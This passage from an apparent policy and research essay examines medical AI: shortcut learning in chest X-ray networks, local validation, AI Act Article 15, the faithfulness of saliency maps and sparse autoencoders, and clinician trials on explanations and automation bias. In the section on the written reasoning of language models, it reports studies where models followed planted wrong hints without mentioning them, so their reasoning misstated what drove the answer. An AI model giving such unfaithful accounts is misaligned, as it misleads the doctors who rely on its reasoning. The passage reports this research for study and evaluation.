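The high figure was misleading because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. The network could do something similar, since a version trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. One clue was the metal token that staff place at the edge of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were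 enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the network exploited this, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions. When both institutions had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, which made the shortcut stronger, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same institutions but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

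Testing at another hospital exposes this kind of shortcut, as it did for the COVID-19 networks, but it can't expose one that exists everywhere. A network that relied on chest drains, an example from Zech and colleagues, might do well at every hospital that uses them.

The loss is often smaller than in the Indiana test. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review of six studies, lists a CE-marked prostate cancer program whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91 at outside hospitals, and a chest CT network whose AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

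A recent test of a chest X-ray program sold in Europe is especially relevant to the pneumothorax network. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) checked the CE-marked program's findings against CT scans of the same 940 patients at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. The program found 19 of the 21 collapsed lungs that were visible on the X-rays, but it also raised 21 false alarms, so a little over half of its pneumothorax flags were wrong. The share of lung nodules and masses it found ranged from 58% to 83% across hospitals. Some hospitals had very few cases, and the researchers treat these differences as a reason for local checks, not as proof that the program works worse in any one place.

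### Local validation and monitoring

Supporters of the view reply that hospitals should test for this problem directly. London wants developers to test each system on data from varied settings, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and reassess its accuracy as conditions change. Basar and colleagues call for validation at each site and monitoring after installation. The Swedish researchers planned to store their trial's mammograms so they could run updated versions of the AI on them and compare the results with the women's outcomes.

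Local validation can be slow when a disease is rare. On a general ward where 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, 1,000 X-rays contain about 20 cases. If the network finds 18 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. To estimate a rate of 90% to within about six percentage points, the hospital needs 100 cases, or roughly 5,000 X-rays. Radiologists must also read the images that the network did not flag to find the cases it missed.

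How well monitoring works depends on how soon a hospital learns whether a program's output was correct. For the X-ray network, a radiologist reads every image anyway, so the hospital can compare her report with the flag within hours. In breast screening, interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the software. The sepsis program is even harder to monitor, because if a doctor acts on a warning and the patient never develops sepsis, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records, although it may have saved her life. Programs whose outputs doctors can't check at the bedside are therefore often the hardest to monitor, which weakens the case for relying on performance data alone.

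### A performance rule and Article 15

The AI Act has its own provision on performance, Article 15. The European Commission's page on Article 15 summarises it as a duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. A rule that followed London and Babic would go further:

| Performance-first rule | Article 15 |
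|---|---|
| Accuracy at least as good as usual care | "Appropriate" accuracy, with no figure |
| Tests at hospitals that supplied no training data | No express requirement |
| Clinical trials with the intended users, at least for higher-risk devices | No requirement |
| Checks at each hospital, then regular reassessment | Consistent performance throughout the system's life |

The MDR separately requires a clinical evaluation of every device, so the gap for the pneumothorax network is narrower than it appears in the table. But Article 15 alone leaves much to judgement. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, includes a system that warns people when performance drops, and leaves the assessor to decide whether the accuracy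 thresholds suit the intended use.

The choice of accuracy metric can matter as much as the level of accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a systematic review, describes an emergency department sample in which 99.7% of the X-rays that an AI cleared had no pneumothorax. Only 4 of the 346 patients had one, and the AI missed one of the four. A program that never flagged anybody would have scored 98.8%. A provider could truthfully declare the 99.7%, but the share of cases missed would tell a radiologist much more. Under Article 15(2), the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, which could eventually limit providers' freedom to choose the metric.

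Article 15 could also count against interpretable models. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level of accuracy to a system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Companies don't have to sell the most accurate model available. But if an interpretable pneumothorax detector missed far more cases than the leading deep networks, its manufacturer could easily satisfy Articles 13 and 14 and still have trouble with Article 15.

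## Do explanation methods show what the network computed?

Adding a saliency map to a deep network does not reduce its accuracy, but the map can meet a duty to explain only if it is faithful to what the network computed. A wrong explanation shown beside a score of 0.88 may leave a radiologist worse off than no explanation.

### Hiding what the map highlights

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) calls a saliency map faithful if it marks every region that substantially influences the network's output, and no others. Suppose the pneumothorax network scores an X-ray 0.88 and the map is brightest over the top of the left lung. To test the map, a tester covers the brightest tenth of the image and runs the network again. If the score drops to 0.30, the network was using something there. If it only drops to 0.86, the map is wrong. The tester should also cover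 a random tenth for comparison, because any damage to an image may lower the score.

A full deletion test covers the image's regions one by one, starting with the brightest on the map, and records the network's confidence at each step. If the map is faithful, the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the brightest regions first, so a faithful map gives a large area.

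The difficulty is deciding what to put in the hole. A black square on a scan is a strange object that the network never met in training, and confidence may fall because of the square itself. Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this matters with a network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They compared seven kinds of saliency map on 116 test scans. These are the deletion results for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and a relative of it designed for this type of network (lower is better):

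| What replaced the hidden regions | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Nothing (the network skips the region) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When black squares covered the regions, Grad-CAM was hardly better than choosing regions at random. When the network skipped the regions instead, which the researchers consider the soundest option, Grad-CAM was much better than random. This is evidence that its maps track something the network uses. However, the network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and the ranking of methods may differ for more accurate networks. A manufacturer could also run the test in several ways and report the most favorable result.

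### Scrambling the network

A saliency map that explains a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using a network trained to recognise everyday photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the last layer until no learned weights were left, and redrew the maps after each step.

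Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a great deal, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same throughout. Guided Backprop discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks to memorise them. These networks got more than 95% of their training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the image. The researchers give the example of CT scans. If someone assigned the diagnoses at random and the maps stayed the same, the maps could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

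Maps can survive this treatment because of how image networks are built. The researchers showed that in a one-layer network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the sums around it are above zero. This pattern stays the same across a plain area and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even if the weights are random. An edge detector, a simple program that needs no training, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps. On a chest X-ray, such a map would probably outline the ribs, the heart and the border of the lung, so a radiologist looking for a lung edge would find it marked.

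Integrated Gradients is closely related to the method that DeGrave's group used on the COVID-19 networks. Its maps looked much the same after the scrambling, even though the pixels that counted for and against the prediction had changed completely. Someone inspecting the maps by eye could therefore mistake a scrambled network for a working one.

Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends partly on how the tester draws the random weights, though methods that leave the gradients unmodified were again sensitive to scrambling. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that it also depends on the images. When a picture shows one object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, so maps from a trained and a random network may look alike without either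 being wrong. The study therefore used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object in these pictures and passed the check.

Failing the scrambling test is a warning, but it doesn't prove that a method is useless. Passing it shows only that the method's output depends on the network's weights. Grad-CAM's maps do depend on them, but they could still miss half of what produced a score.

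### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Hospitals and companies more often judge a map by whether it highlights the diseased area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) tested seven saliency methods this way. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays, and the study compared the maps with these outlines. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely people agree. The comparison included only images on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so that the maps would not be marked down for the network's mistakes.

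Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all seven were significantly worse than the radiologists. For seven of the ten findings in the preprint, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline significantly less often than the point the radiologists chose. The maps did worst on findings that were small, long or irregularly shaped, and a thin rim of air around a lung is both small and long. However, Grad-CAM matched the outlines of two findings, both hazy areas of lung, better than the second group of radiologists did.

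The network detected medical devices, a category that includes chest drains, very well, with an AUC of 0.969. But the brightest point of the map was on the device only 36% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists' point. This casts doubt on whether a map would reveal a network's reliance on drains.

Saporta and colleagues point out two possible explanations for this. The network may have recognised the devices, but the map misplaced them. Or the map may be right, and the network relied on something else, such as other signs that the patient was very ill. Comparing maps with outlines cannot distinguish these explanations, because the map would fail to match the outlines in either case.

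Some newer results look better. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the radiologists' outline on 91% of 912 images. The few tumours the maps missed or barely marked were mostly under 3 mm wide or faint. In *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray study, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but they reviewed only images that the network had classified correctly. Neither measure tests whether the network used the highlighted area.

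In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured both localization and faithfulness on the same network, which sorts brain tumours into three types. They used 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients and trained the network with and without a penalty for disagreement between the Grad-CAM maps of an image and its cropped or flipped copy.

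| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total brightness inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The maps moved towards the tumour, but their scores got worse on the deletion test and better on the insertion test. On a third faithfulness test, both versions scored 0.57. The differences in scores are small and come from a single dataset, so they may be noise, and they don't show that the maps became more faithful.

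Earlier research also found that these images are flawed because the type of tumour can be predicted from information outside it, such as which slice of the brain someone chose to include. For pituitary tumours, the network was right more than 94% of the time, but the map's brightest point was in the tumour less than 13% of the time. Training that moves the maps onto the tumour could make such a network look sound without changing what it relies on.

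### The right place is not yet the reason

Suppose a map of the pneumothorax network passes the deletion test and is brightest at the top of the left lung, where the radiologist sees a collapse. She still doesn't know what the network responded to there. A drain often ends in the pocket of air she is looking for, and one Grad-CAM cell, 2.5 cm wide, can cover the tip of the drain, a rib and the edge of the lung. If she is thinking about the lung edge, she will probably assume the network responded to it too, a confirmation bias that Adebayo and colleagues warn of.

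Missing features are even harder to show. Saporta and colleagues note that part of the evidence for a pneumothorax is the absence of normal lung markings near the chest wall. A map can colour the empty area but cannot show that the missing markings mattered.

To settle the question for one image, an engineer can edit out the drain, leave the lung edge alone and run the network again.

Vision-language models, which can answer questions about an X-ray in words, often come with heat maps of their "attention", the weight the model gives each part of the image while it composes the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, divided each X-ray into up to 256 patches, hid them one at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted. In the medical model MedGemma, the correlation between attention and the effect of hiding a patch was −0.10, so the heat maps were, if anything,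 slightly dimmer where the image mattered more. On a second dataset the correlation was about +0.06, which is hardly more useful. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation, but 99.1% of its answers were the same when it received no image, so the image had almost no effect for a heat map to explain.

Two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM passed the comparison with radiologists' outlines, which suggests that the test works. But to pass, they only had to do better than they did with shuffled outlines. One passed even though the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the true outline just 37.5% of the time.

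### When methods disagree

Two explanation methods can both depend on the network and still give different reasons for the same output. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four methods to a model's prediction of one person's income. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the first of 12 inputs, while DiCE, which uses counterfactuals, attributed the most to the ninth. In a credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

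The explanation also depends on which model the company trained. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. In a worse case, Bordt and colleagues found it hard to tell apart the SHAP explanations for two classifiers, one trained on real breast cancer data with 96% accuracy and the other trained on the same data with random labels.

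Bordt and colleagues argue that better software cannot fix this, because there is no single correct way to divide credit among the inputs of a complicated function. In the sepsis example, SHAP splits the joint effect equally, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the program requires it. Testers can rule out methods that ignore the network, but Bordt and colleagues see no fact that could show which of two sensible methods is correct.

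Somebody has to choose which explanation to show, and usually it is the company whose product is being explained. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may sue. They place medical diagnosis partly on the cooperative side, since a company that sells a skin cancer detector wants doctors to use it well. That is reasonable in routine use, but less so after the pneumothorax network has missed a collapsed lung and the patient has hired a lawyer, because the manufacturer then has a strong reason to prefer the explanation that makes the miss look understandable.

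They conclude that if society won't give a provider this discretion, it should forbid the black box in that setting and require an interpretable model. A milder remedy would be for the provider to choose the method and all its settings before the sale and record them in the technical file, so that it can't pick whichever explanation suits it afterwards. This would remove only some of the discretion, because the explanations also depend on the network, which the provider would still have chosen. Draft Annex 22 would do less, because it leaves the choice of method to the drug company.

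Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an examiner needs explanations, since anyone with enough access to check them could usually test the predictions directly. The COVID-19 audit shows that explanations can still help an examiner decide what to test. DeGrave's group could have swapped side markers without any maps, but the maps gave them a reason to try.

### Tracing the computation inside

A more ambitious approach is to read the values inside the network. An inner layer turns each image into a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers, and a single number means little because it takes part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a much longer dictionary:

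x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of numbers, each d is a dictionary entry learned in training, and each f is that entry's strength in this image. Training makes the sum match x as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Researchers hope each entry, or feature, will then stand for one recognisable thing, such as a rib or a chest drain.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, did this for two large image models, using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. They report that ten features kept 87.8% of the AUC of one model, BiomedParse, at recognising anatomy. That percentage overstates the result because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The full model's AUC was 0.907 and the ten features gave about 0.80, so they kept roughly 73% of the full model's improvement over guessing.

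To name the features, the researchers had a language model describe the images that activated each one most strongly. A second copy of the model then had to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 70 of 100 features from BiomedParse and 83 of 100 from the other model, DINOv3. Guessing would give 20 in each case. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that features from a chest X-ray model were easier to interpret than the model's raw values.

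No clinician checked the names in Wesp's study. The scans showed only normal anatomy, so we can't tell from the results whether a feature for a collapsed lung would appear.

Sparse autoencoders also need a version of the scrambling test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings the usual quality scores were similar for trained language models and models with random weights. Wesp and colleagues included a control with random weights. The autoencoder reconstructed the values of a randomly weighted BiomedParse nearly as well as those of the trained one, but the random model's AUC was only 0.61 to 0.65. Their score for whether a feature stands for a single thing was clearly higher for DINOv3 (0.36 to 0.71) than for the random model (0.04 to 0.20). Trained BiomedParse scored 0.04 to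 0.39, so some of its autoencoders did no better than the random control.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares a fully trained autoencoder with one in which parts of the autoencoder itself are frozen at random values. Medical autoencoders should also have to beat this baseline.

Even an accurately named feature does not explain a diagnosis, because a network may detect a chest drain without its score depending on it. Engineers still have to change the feature and see whether the score moves. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe research that came close to this. It traced a fault in MedGemma, which changed its answer when someone rephrased a question, to one feature in the model's 17th layer. Retraining the layers around that feature reduced the problem. But in Sadanandan and Behzadan's own tests, the retrained model's attention still did not line up with the parts of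 the image that mattered, so its heat maps were no more trustworthy than before.

### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer a medical question. This may seem the best kind of explanation because a doctor can read it without special training. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reasoning reflects what determined the answer, using 100 medical exam questions and three leading models of 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

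In one experiment, researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. ChatGPT chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, although the models had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasoning, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. This is strong evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer and could check whether the reasoning mentioned it. If a doctor includes her own suspicion in a question, a model might similarly repeat it and support it with a fluent medical argument that doesn't mention her influence.

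Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out, one at a time, the pieces of the question used in the reasoning. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a sound answer can stay the same when one is removed.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger test, with 14 models and about 364,000 generated answers. They changed clinical details in the questions, such as the patient's sex or the severity of the illness. In one example, they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", but the model still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. In 72.9% of such edits, neither the written reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. Accuracy also stayed about the same when they damaged the reasoning text or asked for an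 answer without any reasoning.

The 72.9% figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model was often right not to change it. Reasoning that omits an irrelevant change of sex isn't necessarily unfaithful either. Most of the models were small and free for anyone to download, and the reasoning text was unavailable for the three commercial models. The mountain sickness example is still a clear failure, because the reasoning text described a question the model had not been asked.

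*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, calls faithfulness the clearest gap and found no clinical study that compared a model's internal processing with the reasoning it wrote. For now, a doctor can check the claims in a model's written reasoning against the patient and the medical literature, but can't treat that reasoning as a record of why the model gave its answer.

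### Tests with a known answer

The hint experiment works because the experimenters planted the cause themselves. Researchers could do the same with X-rays by pasting a faint artificial tube into archived images and training two networks. In the first network's training images, the tube would appear in every image with a pneumothorax and in no others. In the second's, it would appear equally often with and without a pneumothorax, so it would be no help. The researchers could then erase the tube and rerun both networks to confirm that only the first relied on it. Next, they would show each explanation method's output to people who didn't know which network was which. A method would fail if these people couldn't pick out the network that used the tube.

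The hard versions matter most. In one, the tube would lie along the edge of the lung, where a coarse map can't separate the tube from the lung edge. In another, the shortcut would be something with no specific location, such as a slight blur over the whole image. For sparse autoencoders, researchers could check whether a feature for the tube appeared and whether setting that feature to zero removed the tube's effect on the score.

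The people running such tests would have to agree beforehand on what to fill hidden regions with, which random baseline a method must beat, and by how much, because the breast MRI results show that these choices can change whether a method passes. They should also run deletion tests on the network the company sells. Passing a planted test would justify only provisional trust, because a method might find an obvious planted tube and still miss a subtle difference between two hospitals' scanners.

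A company that adds a saliency map to its product can choose both the explanation method and how to test it, unless a harmonised standard or guideline prescribes a test.

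## Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Even if a company sold the pneumothorax network with saliency maps that faithfully showed what it had computed, the radiologist would still have to interpret each map correctly. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on her to notice when the network is wrong, and the case for giving her explanations depends largely on whether they help her do that.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

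Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues published the best-known test in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in the online survey. Each read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI to set a baseline, six included an AI model's predictions, and one included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation beside each prediction and 231 to see only the prediction.

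Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased the others. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account, describes one that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray. For the biased models, they highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour said the team thought these heatmaps were obvious and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

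Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of their judgements right. The table shows how far that figure moved, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the accurate models raised it. Heatmaps recovered about a fifth of that loss, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians who used a biased model with a heatmap were right about 64% of the time, much less often than they would have been without AI. Most of the loss came from diagnosing illnesses that the patients did not have.

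*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying AI instead of explaining it, cites the 9.1-point fall as evidence. Clinicians without heatmaps did slightly worse, so the trial shows that the heatmaps failed to protect clinicians. It doesn't show that the heatmaps caused the harm, although the 9.1-point figure alone suggests this.

It is also easier to rush through an online survey than a real patient's case, and a doctor on a ward could order another test. The clinicians were younger than average, and a radiologist might have read the heatmaps better.

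### Confidence and trust can rise without accuracy

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a much more informative kind of explanation in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their network names features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlines where it found them. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two such features. The 116 clinicians in the study tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the network's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation.

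| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the network | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the network was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the melanomas and the moles that the clinicians got right.)

Seeing the network's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding an explanation raised it by less than one more point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). But with explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12%, and their trust in the network's decisions rose by 18%. Greater confidence without greater accuracy gives them less reason to recheck a diagnosis. Clinicians also agreed slightly more often with the network's wrong diagnoses, though this may be chance too, since the confidence interval runs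 from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. For explanations to improve oversight, that agreement would need to fall.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In a small study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding an explanation that compared the image with parts of earlier ones reduced the error to 14.3 days, not a significant improvement. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them, and neither their experience nor their prior opinion of AI predicted which ones.

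### Two studies that found a benefit

The dermatology group got a better result in a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the network's diagnosis alone and then with an explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations second and on the same images, so some of the gain may come from having seen the images before. The researchers cite studies suggesting doctors rarely remember medical images well enough for this to matter.

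An explanation can make doctors' diagnoses more accurate while leading them to catch fewer of a network's errors. Suppose a radiologist's first opinion differs from the network's on 100 X-rays, and the network is right about 80 of them. If she gives way half the time, regardless of who is right, she ends up right on 50 X-rays, 40 by giving way and 10 by holding firm. If a persuasive explanation makes her give way 70% of the time, still regardless of who is right, she ends up right on 62, but she corrects only 6 of the network's 20 errors instead of 10.

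In the 2025 study, explanations may have raised dermatologists' accuracy without helping them catch more of the network's errors. Among the 753 readings in the eye-tracking analysis, dermatologists disagreed with the network 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The network was more accurate than they were, at least on its own test images, so agreeing with it more often would raise their accuracy.

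The largest reported benefit comes from a randomised experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, as either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

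The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors, but their figures hardly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning repeated its diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis with only a brief text did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text was correct. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases against 75%), so part of the benefit may have come from better advice. In cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

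### What separates help from harm

Reviews of the research have also found mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

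*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, finding that 23 of 34 imaging studies reported better decisions. But these include a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and then only to 88.5% with explanations. Only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one was mixed and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had chosen because they were wrong.

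Clinicians' accuracy depends most on whether the AI is right. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of 223 dermatologists, correct advice raised accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%. Explanations can increase the harm from incorrect advice. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations led clinicians to accept wrong recommendations more often, although in two others explanations of wrong advice lowered their trust in it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, so explanations can have the effect that Article 14 depends on.

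Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then with a language model that cites medical literature. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the model's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who had already changed their minds may have judged the sources more generously. Still, evidence that looks good seems to persuade doctors even when the answer is wrong.

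The form of an explanation also matters. Radiologists who got GPT-4's ranked list of five diagnoses followed its first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong, at least twice as often as those who got a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. In a breast cancer study that Ud Din and colleagues rate as one of the more reliable, 28 clinicians understood explanations less well and diagnosed less accurately as the detail increased. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations of a particular patient's result helped more than general accounts of how a model works, a point in favour of the broad reading of Article 14.

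Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice from an AI. When the AI was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. Studies disagree about who benefits most from explanations. A study summarised in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that less experienced clinicians did, while in the 2024 melanoma study the most experienced did.

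In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, time limits made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone, but those with AI made up the difference by relying on it. This helps when the AI is right, but a clinician in a hurry has less chance to notice when it is wrong. Explanations also take effort to read. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists made about a sixth more fixations, or pauses of the eye on one spot, when they had explanations. A radiologist with a long queue may skip the map, or glance at it and feel reassured.

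### Confidence scores, deferral and training

Besides giving explanations, a network could help someone oversee it by showing a confidence score, flagging images unlike its training data, or leaving some images to the radiologist.

Showing a program's confidence does not seem to be enough on its own. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians trusted the network about equally whether it reported high or low certainty (6.95 against 6.96 on average). *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) gave five experts uncertainty scores for a program that classifies blood cells, and they still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining why the program was uncertain made the experts more confident in correct predictions and less confident in incorrect ones with high uncertainty. The researchers reported no such improvement for incorrect predictions with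 low uncertainty. Overseers most need help with these errors because the program gives no warning of them.

A network that estimates its own uncertainty could refer uncertain cases to a clinician. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared physicians and a model at finding signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. The model was more accurate on easy images and the physicians on difficult ones. A strategy in which the model read every image first and referred uncertain cases to a physician outperformed either working alone. This result is also encouraging for warnings about unusual images, but those warnings need a separate test of how far an image differs from the training data, because a network can be very confident about an X-ray from a scanner it was never trained on.

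Some designs slow doctors down, for example by making them commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that such "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance but makes a tool less pleasant to use. The two imaging studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that reduced automation bias used related methods. One added friction, and the other showed contrasting explanations for different diagnoses. But in a study that Jackson and colleagues describe, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice first. Delaying the advice may therefore help doctors catch more of the AI's errors but also lead them to ignore more of its good advice. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists read the images before they saw the AI's marks, and the trial did not test showing the marks first.

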